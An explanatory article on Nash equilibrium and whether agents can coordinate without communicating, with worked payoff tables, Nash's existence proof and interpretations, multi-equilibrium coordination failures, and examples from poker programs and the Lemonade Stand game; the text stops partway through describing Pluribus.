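# Nash equilibrium as a way for agents to choose strategies without communicating, and its limits for coordination

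## What is a Nash equilibrium?

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent in a game, in which no agent can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. The agents can be people, companies, animals, robots or programs. Nash equilibrium is the most common solution concept in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several agents do. Economists use it to analyse auctions and competition between firms, biologists use a version of it to study animal behaviour, and engineers use it for traffic and wireless networks.

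The idea is named after the American mathematician John Nash, who defined it and proved its main theorem in about a page while a graduate student at Princeton, in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950). *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) gave a longer account with a simpler proof. The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot had used the same reasoning in 1838, but only for firms deciding how much to produce. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book founded game theory, had a solution for zero-sum games, in which two agents play and one agent's gain is always the other's loss. Nash's concept applies to both zero-sum and other games, with any number of agents, as Axtell explains in *The Nash Equilibrium*.

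People often conclude from the idea of a Nash equilibrium that agents can act sensibly together without talking to each other, because each can work out the equilibrium and play its own part.

### Games and payoffs

A game consists of a set of agents, the strategies available to each, and the payoff each agent receives for every combination of strategies. A combination with one strategy for each agent is called a strategy profile. Each agent's payoff depends on the whole profile, so an agent cannot judge its own strategy without considering the others'. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) treats this dependence as the defining feature of the situations that non-cooperative game theory studies. "Non-cooperative" means that nobody can enforce an agreement from outside. There may still be no conflict between the agents, as in the first game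 below.

A payoff is a number that stands for how much an agent prefers an outcome, and it should include everything the agent cares about. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) point out in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* that a person who feels guilty about exploiting a partner is playing a different game from one who cares only about money, even if the cash prizes are the same. The two games can have different equilibria.

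A table can show the whole game when there are two agents with a few actions each. One agent picks the row and the other picks the column. The first number in each cell is the row agent's payoff and the second is the column agent's.

In the passing-side game, two vehicles approach each other head-on on a road wide enough for both, and each moves to its own left or right. They pass safely if both move left or both move right.

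| Passing side | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the give-way game, two vehicles meet at a single-lane passage. Each would rather go first, but a collision is far worse than waiting, and if both wait, neither gets through.

| Give-way game | Go | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Go** | −4, −4 | 3, 1 |
| **Wait** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing.

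| Stag hunt | Stag | Hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

### Best responses and equilibrium

An agent's best response is a strategy that gives it the highest expected payoff given the others' strategies. In the give-way game, the best response to Go is Wait (1 is better than −4) and the best response to Wait is Go (3 is better than 0). A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which every agent's strategy is a best response to the others'.

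To write this as an inequality, let s be a strategy profile, sᵢ agent i's strategy in it, s₋ᵢ the strategies of everyone else, and uᵢ agent i's payoff. The profile s is a Nash equilibrium if

uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ)

for every agent i and every strategy tᵢ that agent i could use instead. Only one agent's strategy differs between the two sides. The definition does not cover two agents switching together, and this matters in the stag hunt.

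Holt and Roth (2004) give a test in *The Nash equilibrium*. A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no agent would want to reconsider after all the agents announced their strategies at the same moment. Applying this test to each cell of a payoff table finds the equilibria in which every agent takes one definite action.

In the passing-side game, Left-Left is a Nash equilibrium because a vehicle that switches alone lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. Right-Right is an equilibrium for the same reason. The other two outcomes are not equilibria, because either vehicle would gain by switching alone.

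The give-way game also has two such equilibria, and in each of them one vehicle goes and the other waits. The vehicle that goes would get 0 instead of 3 if it waited, and the vehicle that waits would get −4 instead of 1 if it went. Both waiting is not an equilibrium, because either vehicle could get 3 instead of 0 by going. Both going is not an equilibrium either, because either vehicle could get 1 instead of −4 by waiting.

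In the stag hunt, Stag-Stag is an equilibrium because a hunter who switches to hare gets 3 instead of 4. Hare-Hare is also an equilibrium because a hunter who switches to stag gets 0 instead of 2. Both hunters would prefer Stag-Stag, but neither can get there from Hare-Hare by switching alone, so an equilibrium can be worse for everyone than another outcome.

Even when a game has only one equilibrium, that equilibrium can be worse for every agent than another outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two agents does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. With Osborne and Rubinstein's payoffs, each agent gets 1 from mutual defection but would get 6 if both cooperated.

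The definition also doesn't explain how agents arrive at an equilibrium. Osborne and Rubinstein stress that the concept is static, meaning that it identifies profiles that are stable against a change by any one agent but includes no process of reasoning or adjustment that would lead agents to them. Any argument that separate agents will reach an equilibrium therefore needs more than the definition.

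### Mixed strategies

So far every strategy has been pure, meaning one definite action. Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. In matching pennies, two agents each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ, so in every outcome the loser would have won by showing the other side.

Some games, such as matching pennies, have an equilibrium only if agents can randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, and agents then compare expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by probability. In the only equilibrium of matching pennies, each agent shows heads half the time. Axtell gives rock-paper-scissors as the three-action version, with each action played a third of the time. Holt and Roth mention an inspector who audits at random and a poker player who sometimes bluffs. They also describe a second interpretation,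 in which no individual randomises and the probabilities are shares of a population. For vehicles, this could mean that some fraction of the fleet always goes and the rest always wait.

The give-way game has a mixed equilibrium as well as its two pure ones. We can find it by considering one vehicle's choice, with p as the chance that the other vehicle goes.

- Going pays −4 with probability p and 3 with probability 1 − p, so it pays −4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 7p on average.
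- Waiting pays 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it pays p on average.

If one of these is larger, the vehicle should take that action every time. Nash turned this observation into a general condition: an equilibrium strategy gives positive probability only to actions that are best against what the others do. A vehicle that sometimes goes and sometimes waits must therefore expect the same from both:

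3 − 7p = p, so 8p = 3 and p = 3/8.

The game is symmetric, so each vehicle goes with probability 3/8 and has an expected payoff of 3/8, or 0.375. The probability is 9/64 that both go, 25/64 that both wait, and 30/64 that exactly one goes. Weighting one vehicle's payoffs by these probabilities gives the same expected payoff, 24/64.

That is a poor result, since even the vehicle that waits in a pure equilibrium gets 1. Osborne and Rubinstein find the same pattern in a game where two people want to meet but prefer different concerts. The mixed equilibrium gives each person an expected payoff of 2/3, while either pure equilibrium gives each at least 1.

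In the mixed equilibrium, a vehicle facing an opponent that goes 3/8 of the time does equally well whatever it does, so it has no reason of its own to go exactly 3/8 of the time. Its probability has to be 3/8 to leave the *other* vehicle indifferent. A vehicle that deviates from this equilibrium loses nothing as long as the other does not react, whereas one that deviates from a pure equilibrium immediately loses 3 or 5 points.

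The same calculation gives a third equilibrium in the other two games. In the passing-side game, each vehicle picks Left half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. In the stag hunt, each hunter hunts the stag with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 8/3, or about 2.67. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) notes that a game has an odd number of equilibria unless its payoffs are degenerate, which roughly means that they contain special ties. A non-degenerate game with two known equilibria therefore has at least one more.

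### Why every finite game has an equilibrium

Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game, meaning one with finitely many agents and actions, has at least one equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. The proof constructs a rule that revises strategy profiles and shows that the rule leaves at least one profile unchanged.

The rule works as follows. Start from any profile of mixed strategies. For each action open to an agent, work out how much more the agent would get by taking that action for certain than it gets now. If the difference is positive, call it the action's gain, and otherwise set the gain to zero. Then shift weight towards the actions with positive gains:

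new weight of an action = (old weight + its gain) / (1 + the sum of the agent's gains).

Dividing by the denominator makes the weights add up to 1 again. Suppose both vehicles in the give-way game go half the time. Going then has an expected payoff of −0.5, waiting has 0.5, and the current average is 0. Waiting has a gain of 0.5 and going has none, so the new weight of going is 0.5/1.5, or one third. If both vehicles instead start by going 3/8 of the time, neither action has a gain and the weights stay the same.

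This rule is continuous, meaning that a small change in the starting profile makes only a small change in the revised one. Brouwer's fixed point theorem therefore guarantees a profile that the rule leaves unchanged. For a single probability between 0 and 1, the plot of the new value against the old is a continuous curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge. The curve must touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the new value equals the old. Brouwer's theorem extends this to the many-dimensional space of strategy profiles.

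The last step is to show that an unchanged profile must be an equilibrium. Among the actions an agent currently uses, at least one yields no more than the agent's average payoff, so its gain is zero. If any other action had a positive gain, the denominator would exceed 1 and the weight of the zero-gain action would shrink. But the profile is unchanged, so every gain must be zero, and no agent can improve by switching to any action. Mixing actions cannot help either, because a mixture yields an average of its actions' payoffs.

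In his 1950 proof, Nash instead matched each profile with all the profiles made of best responses to it, then used a theorem by Shizuo Kakutani to find a profile that is a best response to itself. Lyu and Li (2026), in *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean*, wrote out the proof based on Brouwer's theorem in 4,768 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

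The theorem covers only finite games, and an infinite game may have no equilibrium. For example, if two agents each name a whole number and the larger number wins, the loser could always have won by naming a larger one. The theorem proves that an equilibrium exists but doesn't give a way to find it. Milionis and colleagues call the proof "famously nonconstructive", and applying the revision rule repeatedly may not lead to an equilibrium.

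### What "no communication" means

In Nash's theory, every agent chooses alone, "without collaboration or communication". This means the agents exchange no messages before they act and see no shared random signal.

The mathematics assumes the second part. The 9/64 chance of a collision above is 3/8 times 3/8, which is correct only if each vehicle makes its own random draw. A traffic light at the passage would break that assumption, even if the vehicles exchanged no messages. Osborne and Rubinstein give the example of two people who each wake up in a good or bad mood and act on it. If their moods are independent, their behaviour can match a mixed equilibrium. If the weather affects both moods, their actions become correlated and can produce patterns of play that independent choices cannot.

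The theory can account for communication. Nash proposed modeling negotiation as part of a larger game in which each step is a move. Saying that agents cannot communicate therefore means that the game has no moves for sending messages.

Agents without communication can still know the same payoff table and share a design, as two vehicles from one factory do when they run the same program. But their random draws must be separate, so two vehicles that read their random numbers from the same list do not count as agents without communication.

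A shared design can also make coordination harder. If two identical vehicles reach the one-lane passage and nothing distinguishes their positions, their common program gives both the same strategy. Nash proved that a game with this kind of symmetry always has an equilibrium in which the agents use the same strategy. In the give-way game, the only such equilibrium is the mixed one, in which each vehicle has an expected payoff of 0.375 and they collide about one time in seven.

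## Why is a Nash equilibrium said to let agents decide without communicating?

The usual argument has four steps:

1. Every agent knows the game: who the agents are, what each can do, and what each gets from every combination of actions.
2. Each agent computes a Nash equilibrium of the game on its own.
3. Each agent plays its own part of the equilibrium it computed.
4. No agent gains by deviating while the others play their parts, so the plan needs neither messages nor enforcement.

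The definition of a Nash equilibrium guarantees only step 4's claim about deviating, and only when all the agents are playing their parts of the same equilibrium. Nash's existence theorem guarantees that a finite game has at least one equilibrium to compute in step 2. Neither implies that the agents will all compute the same one.

Suppose a northbound and a southbound vehicle meet at the one-lane passage. The northbound vehicle computes the equilibrium in which northbound traffic goes, and the southbound vehicle computes the one in which southbound traffic goes. Each has solved the game correctly and plays its part in the equilibrium it found, so both go, collide and get −4 each.

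*Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) calls an outcome self-enforcing if no agent has an incentive to deviate when somebody recommends it to all of them. This definition assumes a recommendation, so it doesn't explain how agents would select the same plan without one. For example, "northbound goes" is self-enforcing once both vehicles have adopted it, but so is "southbound goes", and the payoffs favour neither. The prisoner's dilemma avoids this problem because it has only one equilibrium.

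In 1951, Nash published an example of the problem, a game with two pure equilibria. In one, the first agent gets 1 and the second gets 2, and the other reverses these payoffs. If each agent plays its part of the equilibrium it prefers, the first gets −4 and the second gets −1. Nash labelled the game "unsolvable" and added that "empirical tests show a tendency" towards one of the equilibria, but gave no details of the tests.

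### The rational interpretation

In his 1951 paper, Nash assumed that agents do not communicate. He did not argue there that agents who cannot talk will do as well as agents who can. He gave his reasons for expecting an equilibrium at all in his 1950 doctoral thesis, which offers two interpretations of the concept. He left both out of his published papers, as Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues pointed out at a seminar marking his Nobel Prize (*The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, 1994).

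The rational interpretation applies to a game that agents play once. Nash looked for a rational prediction of their behaviour that was unique, that the agents could deduce and use, and that gave none of them a reason to act against it once they knew it. He concluded that such a prediction must be an equilibrium.

Van Damme traces this style of argument to von Neumann and Morgenstern, who assumed that a satisfactory theory of rational play exists and then worked out what it could recommend. The theory can be pictured as a book, read by all the agents, that lists what each should do in every game. If the book recommended that both vehicles go, a vehicle that expected the other to follow this advice would wait instead. Agents who know that everyone has read the book will therefore all follow it only if each agent's recommended strategy is a best response to the others'.

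This shows that a unique recommendation must be an equilibrium, but not that a unique recommendation exists. Van Damme asks how a rational prediction can be unique when a game has several equilibria. He also considers a theory that may allow each player several actions, as long as each action is a best response to some belief about which of their allowed actions the others will take. In the give-way game, such a theory allows both vehicles to choose either Go or Wait, since Go is best against Wait and Wait is best against Go, so it allows both to choose Go and collide.

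Nash applied the rational interpretation to games he called solvable, in which strategies taken from different equilibria still form an equilibrium when combined. For other games, he said only that good heuristic reasons can sometimes be found for narrowing the set of equilibria. He also called the interpretation "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing" one, because it requires agents to know the full structure of the game.

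In 1945 the economist Leonid Hurwicz described a problem that seemed logically unsolvable. An agent's rational action depends on what the others do, but nobody can take their behaviour as known if the others are trying to be rational too. Streb (2015), in *Nash's interpretations of equilibrium*, argues that Nash solved this problem, since agents who know the game can work out everyone's action at once.

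Cournot's example of two owners of mineral springs shows how agents can reach an equilibrium without communicating. In Streb's numerical version, the price is 8 minus the owners' total output, and production costs nothing. If one owner sells q units, the other earns x(8 − x − q) from selling x units, which is highest at x = (8 − q)/2. Both outputs are best responses only if x = (8 − x)/2, so each owner sells 8/3 (about 2.67) units and earns about 7.1. Each owner can work this out alone and be confident that the other will get the same answer, because the game has no other equilibrium.

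The owners still don't get the best result available to them, which is to earn 8 each by selling 2 units each. But an owner who raised output to 2.67 while the other stayed at 2 would earn 8.9 and leave the other with 6.7. Talking alone would not solve this because, as Cournot recognised, the owners would need a formal agreement that bound them both.

### The mass-action interpretation

Nash's other interpretation requires much less of the agents. They don't need to know the structure of the game or be able to reason about it, but they need experience of the payoffs from their own actions. Nash imagined a population of participants for each position in the game, with one participant drawn at random from each population every round. He assumed that the frequency of each action in each population is stable. Participants who have learned which actions give the highest payoff against those frequencies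 will use only those actions, which is the condition for an equilibrium.

In a single pool of vehicles that cannot tell which end of the passage they are at, going has an average payoff of 1.6 and waiting 0.2 if only a fifth of them go. Vehicles would therefore tend to learn from experience to go more often. The two payoffs are equal when 3/8 of the vehicles go, which is the mixed equilibrium. If northbound and southbound vehicles instead form separate populations, all the northbound vehicles could go while all the southbound ones wait. Experience would then reinforce both habits, because a northbound vehicle gets 3 by going instead of 0 by waiting, and a southbound vehicle gets 1 by waiting instead of −4 by going.

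*Evolution and the Low Road to Nash*, an essay on evolutionary game theory, makes the same distinction for a contest between aggressive "hawks" and peaceful "doves". When all the animals belong to one population, the equilibria in which one side is always the hawk are no longer possible, which leaves an even mixture of hawks and doves.

This interpretation can explain how agents settle on one of several equilibria, because past play determines which one. A newcomer to the road doesn't need to deduce that northbound traffic goes first if it has already seen what happens to southbound vehicles that don't wait. But Nash assumed stable frequencies instead of showing that learning produces them, and some vehicles must collide before the others can learn that colliding is bad. Two agents who face a new game once have no past play to learn from, so only the rational interpretation applies to them,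 and it requires a unique prediction.

### How the idea entered artificial intelligence

Michael Genesereth, Matthew Ginsberg and Jeffrey Rosenschein brought the question into AI research with *Cooperation Without Communication* (1986), first written as a report in 1984. The paper starts from the premise that intelligent agents must be able to interact even when they cannot communicate, and examines how different constraints on the agents' actions affect their payoffs. One constraint is a basic form of rationality that applies to individual actions. The paper also considers various assumptions about independence, which concern whether one agent's choice is connected to another's. It then extends rationality from actions to decision procedures, which are rules that take in a game and return an action, and demonstrates the advantages of doing so.

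The prisoner's dilemma shows why that extension matters. Agents that choose independently both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 6 each by cooperating. But suppose both agents run the same decision procedure, the game looks the same from both sides, and the procedure returns a definite action. Both agents then take the same action, so they get either 1 each or 6 each. They do better if the procedure cooperates, even though mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium.

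The same reasoning changes the answer for two identical vehicles in the give-way game. If their common program makes each go with probability p, using separate random draws, the expected payoff for each is

−4p² + 3p(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 4p − 8p².

Each vehicle's expected payoff is highest at p = 1/4, where it is 0.5, compared with 0.375 in the mixed equilibrium. The vehicles also collide one time in sixteen instead of about one in seven. However, owners have an incentive to depart from this program, because secretly changing one vehicle to go every time would raise its expected payoff to 1.25.

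In *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, Dekel and Gul argue that paradoxes based on symmetry come from confusing the conclusions of an equilibrium analysis with assumptions about behaviour. Two rational people may act alike in the prisoner's dilemma, but this results from their separate reasoning and gives neither of them grounds to think that cooperating would make the other cooperate. The objection seems right for two people who reason separately. It has less force for two copies of a program, whose actions match by design, because a programmer who changes the procedure changes both actions.

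In December 1984, Rosenschein and Genesereth's *Deals Among Rational Agents* generalised the earlier framework to include messages and promises, and showed that communication could resolve conflicts between agents.

### Why designers want to avoid communication

Messages take time and capacity. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists limited bandwidth and latency (the delay before a message arrives) among the constraints on real communication channels, and notes that latency is a particular challenge in fast-moving settings. For example, two vehicles approaching a narrow passage may reach it before they finish negotiating. Agents also need enough shared background to interpret each other's messages, so vehicles from different manufacturers could have working radios and still not understand each other.

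Agents that each act on their own copy of a plan don't need a communication channel, which could fail or be jammed by an attacker, or a central controller, whose breakdown would stop them all. Any plan stored in advance has these advantages, including the one in which identical vehicles go a quarter of the time. An equilibrium also protects against self-interest, because no owner gains by reprogramming one vehicle alone. This protection matters much more when the vehicles belong to competing companies than when a single operator controls all of them and wants the best total result.

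### Prediction, advice and shared plans

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* distinguishes theories that predict what agents will do from theories that advise them on what to do. For agents that cannot communicate, it also matters whether the advice goes to one agent or to all.

An economist can use equilibrium to predict behaviour only if people settle on it, through reasoning or experience. Hurwicz doubted that it describes what people do. Streb recounts that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, whose 1957 textbook helped to spread game theory, accepted it as a description where people had formed stable habits by trial and error. They rejected it as advice because a game with several equilibria may leave an agent without a clear recommendation.

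Hurwicz had a different worry about advising an agent to play its equilibrium strategy, which was that the agent can lose heavily if the other agent does something else. This can happen in the give-way game, where a vehicle that follows the mixed equilibrium goes with probability 3/8. Its expected payoff is −0.875 if the other vehicle goes and 1.125 if the other waits. If it instead goes with probability 1/8, its expected payoff is 0.375 whatever the other vehicle does, which is the same as when both play the mixed equilibrium. If an adviser knows nothing about the other vehicle, it is hard to see why they should recommend the equilibrium strategy over this one.

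However, the cautious strategy fails as a plan for both vehicles. Against a vehicle that goes only one time in eight, always going has an expected payoff of 2.125, so either vehicle would do better to abandon the plan once it knew the other was following it. A plan for all the agents has to hold up when each knows that the others are following it. The strongest argument for a Nash equilibrium is that it meets this requirement, because no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone.

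Giving everyone the plan also fills the gap in the original argument, because the planner chooses the equilibrium and the agents don't have to compute one or guess which one the others have computed. If a road authority tells every driver that northbound traffic goes first, drivers have reason to comply without policing. But communication still happens, only earlier, because the rule has to reach all the drivers before they meet. A vehicle whose manufacturer never received the rule still has to guess.

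## When does it work for each agent to pick its equilibrium strategy alone?

Agents can safely choose their strategies separately if every combination of their equilibrium strategies is itself an equilibrium. Game theorists call such equilibria interchangeable. Each agent can then solve the game alone and play its part of whichever equilibrium it finds. If the equilibria are not interchangeable, agents who choose separately can end up with a combination of strategies that is not an equilibrium.

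### Nash's solvable games

The games that Nash called solvable are the ones that meet this condition. More exactly, take any equilibrium and replace one agent's strategy with one that the same agent uses in some other equilibrium. The game is solvable if the result is always an equilibrium too. If (s; rᵢ) stands for the profile s with agent i's strategy replaced by rᵢ, the condition is:

if s and (t; rᵢ) are equilibria, then (s; rᵢ) is an equilibrium.

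For each agent, we can list every strategy it uses in at least one equilibrium. Nash proved that in a solvable game, any choice of one strategy from each list is an equilibrium, so the set of equilibria is the product of the lists. For three agents, the proof starts with any strategies s₁, s₂ and s₃ from their respective lists. Some equilibrium contains s₁, because s₁ is on the first agent's list. By the condition above, replacing the second agent's strategy with s₂ still gives an equilibrium, and replacing the third agent's with s₃ then gives the equilibrium (s₁, s₂, s₃). Each agent in such a game can therefore choose from its own list without knowing what the others chose from theirs.

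Nash's Example 3 is a game without this property:

| Example 3 | α | β |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **a** | 1, 1 | −10, −10 |
| **b** | −10, −10 | 1, 1 |

Nash called one game unsolvable even though its two agents want exactly the same thing. One agent chooses a or b, and the other chooses α or β. Both a with α and b with β are equilibria that give each agent 1, while the other two combinations give each agent −10. In a third equilibrium, both agents mix their actions evenly and expect −4.5. Neither agent can guarantee itself more than that alone, so an agent that wants the payoff of 1 has to rely on the other's choice.

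Nash reported that tests of his Example 5, the unsolvable game from the previous section, tended towards one equilibrium. People may have chosen it out of caution, because an agent playing its action in that equilibrium, a or α, can lose at most 1, while an agent playing the alternative can lose 4. But nothing in the definition of equilibrium requires agents to be cautious.

Solvability doesn't guarantee a good payoff. In Example 4, each agent's payoff depends only on what the other does. The first gets 1 if the second plays α and 0 if it plays β, and the second's payoff is set by the first's choice in the same way. Neither can gain by switching, so every profile is an equilibrium and the game is solvable, but an agent may get anything from 0 to 1.

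### Two agents with opposed interests

Two-player zero-sum games are always solvable, and there the payoff is certain as well. Let u be the first agent's expected payoff, so that the second agent gets −u and wants u to be as small as possible. Suppose that (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria. Then

u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′) ≥ u(x, y′) ≥ u(x, y).

- The first step holds because x is the first agent's best response to y.
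- The second holds because y′ is the second agent's best response to x′, so it makes u at least as small as y does.
- The third holds because x′ is the first agent's best response to y′.
- The fourth holds because y is the second agent's best response to x.

The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all four payoffs are equal. Therefore x with y′ is an equilibrium. Against y′, x gives the first agent the same payoff as x′, which is the most it can get. Against x, y′ gives the first agent the same payoff as y, which is the least the second agent can limit it to. The same reasoning shows that x′ with y is an equilibrium.

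The common payoff is called the value of the game. An agent that plays x gets at least the value whatever the other agent does, because y is the most damaging reply to x. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) also gives the converse: if each agent picks a strategy with the best worst-case payoff, the two strategies form an equilibrium. An agent can therefore find its equilibrium strategy by maximising its own worst-case payoff, without any theory of how the other agent thinks.

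The table gives the chance of a goal in a football penalty kick, an example from *Partially Observable Multiagent Reasoning*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*. Left and right are from each player's own point of view, so a keeper who jumps to his left covers a kick to the kicker's right.

| Chance of a goal | Keeper jumps left | Keeper jumps right |
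| --- | --- | --- |
| **Kick left** | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **Kick right** | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Trying to outguess the keeper is circular. A kicker who plans to kick right should expect the keeper to jump left, so he should kick left instead, but then the keeper should jump right, and so on. If he kicks right with probability 0.4, however, he scores with probability 0.48 whichever way the keeper jumps. He could announce the 0.4 in advance without lowering his chance of scoring. But this strategy doesn't take advantage of a bad keeper. Against one who always jumps left, he still scores 48% of the time, though he would score 60% by always kicking left.

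### Unique equilibria and dominated strategies

If a game has only one equilibrium, each agent can pick its strategy alone, since there is no other equilibrium to choose. Cournot's two spring owners, for example, each work out that they should sell 8/3 units. Their game isn't zero-sum, though, so neither owner is guaranteed the equilibrium payoff. If one sells 5 units by mistake, the price falls to 1/3 and the other earns about 0.9 instead of 7.1.

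Agents need even less information when each has a dominant strategy, meaning one that gives it a higher payoff than any alternative, whatever the others do. Defecting in the prisoner's dilemma is an example. An agent with a dominant strategy can choose correctly without knowing the other agents' payoffs or whether they can reason.

Agents can sometimes reach a single answer by removing dominated strategies in rounds. Nash pointed out that eliminating one agent's strategies can make another agent's strategies dominated. This method works for the springs, where an owner's best output is (8 − q)/2 if the other sells q units.

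1. The best output is never above 4, so selling more than 4 is dominated by selling 4.
2. If neither owner sells more than 4, the best output is at least 2, which rules out anything lower.
3. If neither sells less than 2, the best output is at most 3.
4. If neither sells more than 3, the best output is at least 2.5.

The range keeps shrinking around 8/3. Every round after the first relies on an assumption about the other owner. Round 2 requires that owner to be rational, and round 3 requires them to expect others to be rational.

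This method is safe only when the dominating strategy is strictly better whatever the other agent does. In Nash's Example 6, each agent gets 1 if they play a and α, and 0 otherwise. Action b is never better than a, and is worse if the other agent plays α. But b and β also form an equilibrium, because neither agent gains by switching alone. If the agents discard b and β, they will reach the better equilibrium, but an agent that only computes an equilibrium could find the worse one and play b or β.

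Nash applied these methods to a simplified three-player poker game, which he solved with Lloyd Shapley. Each player holds one card, high or low, and can bet a fixed amount. Nash eliminated most of the possible moves, at first chiefly by dominance and then by contradiction, and found exactly one equilibrium. The first player bets a high card only 31% of the time, and the last player, if nobody else has bet, bluffs with a low card 64% of the time. Each player could work this out alone but, unlike the penalty taker, would not be protected if the other two played differently.

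### Poker for two

Two-player poker is zero-sum, and the players swap seats between hands, so neither has a lasting advantage and the value of the match is zero. An equilibrium strategy therefore cannot lose on average, as Brown and Sandholm (2019) explain in *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker*. In rock-paper-scissors it can't win on average either, but in poker it usually does, because opponents make mistakes that cost them money even against a player who doesn't adjust to them.

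Brown and Sandholm say that by 2019 programs had surpassed humans in games including checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker, and that all of these programs came from attempts to approximate an equilibrium rather than exploit opponents' weaknesses. They contrast these with programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, which beat top players until humans learned to beat them. They suggest this may have happened because the programs' training methods were not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

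Poker programs usually find their strategies with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a method from 2007. A program starts by playing randomly against itself. After each simulated hand, it calculates how much more each possible action would have earned, adds the difference to that action's running total of "regret", and in future chooses actions with higher totals more often. In two-player zero-sum games, the program's average strategy approaches an equilibrium.

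*SpinGPT* (2025) briefly reviews the results. In 2015, the program Cepheus came very close to an exact equilibrium for two-player limit Texas hold'em, where the rules fix bet sizes. In 2017, two programs had successes in the much larger no-limit version. A more recent program, GTO Wizard AI, also approximates an equilibrium. In 2022, it beat Slumbot, the 2018 computer poker champion, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets). *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) offers GTO Wizard AI as a standard opponent for testing other AI systems.

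When equilibria are interchangeable, two laboratories can each compute one without communicating. Even if they find different equilibria, the strategies they pick still form an equilibrium together.

### Why three agents are different

The zero-sum proof depends on one agent's loss being the other's gain. With three agents, the second agent's best reply need not be the worst for the first, because the loss may fall on the third. The Lemonade Stand game, invented by Martin Zinkevich, shows what can go wrong. *The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011) describes an island with twelve places for a stand, arranged like the hours on a clock. Three sellers choose places simultaneously, and each earns the distance to the next stand clockwise plus the distance to the next one anticlockwise. If two sellers share a place, they get 6 each and the third gets 12. If all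 three do, they get 8 each. The three payoffs always add up to 24.

Spacing the stands evenly is an equilibrium, with 8 for everyone. But there are four ways to do this, and no reason to prefer one. Suppose Alice computes the equilibrium at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock and sets up at 12. Bob computes the one at 1, 5 and 9 and sets up at 1, while Candy computes the one at 2, 6 and 10 and sets up at 2. Alice and Candy earn 11 each, and Bob, squeezed between them, earns 2, the lowest payoff in the game, even though all three played equilibrium strategies. Brown and Sandholm make the same point with a continuous ring, on which there are infinitely many ways to space the stands evenly. When announcing their poker program, Facebook AI, where Brown also worked, wrote that with more than two players, it is possible to lose while playing an exact equilibrium strategy.

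The competition version has other equilibria. *Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games* (Munoz de Cote, Chapman and colleagues, 2012) shows that if two sellers set up opposite each other, the third earns 6 wherever it goes, and the pair share the other 18. The third seller can't do better by moving, so every such arrangement is an equilibrium. A seller who picks a place at random can expect at least 6 against any pair of opponents, but no strategy guarantees more. This is less than the equal share of 8, whereas with two agents the guaranteed payoff equals the equilibrium payoff.

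Zinkevich and his colleagues ran competitions in 2009 and 2010, in which programs from nine teams played 100 rounds at a time. In his preliminary experiments, a program that never moved had beaten a variety of sophisticated ones. In the competitions, two of the three sellers stood opposite each other in 67.6% of rounds in the first year and 96.7% in the second, compared with about 22.9% for random play. So programs by different designers settled on equilibria in an unsolvable game. They did this over many rounds, with each program able to see where the others had been, so that one stayed put and another moved opposite it. Three strangers who play only once have no earlier rounds to go by.

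Agreeing on an equilibrium doesn't restore the two-player guarantee either. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) describes a game in which player 0 can relax or defend, while players 1 and 2 each attack either player 0 or each other. It is an equilibrium for player 0 to relax while the other two attack each other. If only player 1 switched to attacking player 0, its loss to player 2 would cancel its gain. But if both switched, each would gain and player 0 would lose twice the stake. Player 0 could have defended without lowering its payoff, and defending is also an equilibrium strategy, so the equilibrium condition alone doesn't distinguish the safe choice from the dangerous one.

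This three-player game is zero-sum and consists entirely of contests between pairs, so it is about as close to the two-player case as a three-player game can be. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* (Cai, Candogan and colleagues) proves that in such games equilibrium payoffs need not be unique, equilibrium strategies need not be interchangeable, and an equilibrium strategy need not maximize a player's worst-case payoff.

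### Pluribus

Given these problems, Brown and Sandholm designed Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, to beat elite professionals consistently rather than to play an equilibrium.

Pluribus first used a form of CFR to compute a complete but coarse strategy, the blueprint, by playing against copies of itself. To keep the game manageable, it grouped similar hands together and considered at most 14 bet sizes at any point. The computation took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time. During play, Pluribus mostly followed the blueprint in the first betting round and then searched for a better strategy for the situation it was in. The search allowed for each player to continue with the blueprint or with one of three versions of it, which folded more, called more or raised more. Before acting, Pluribus computed what it would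 do with every hand it might hold, so that its bets would not reveal its actual cards.

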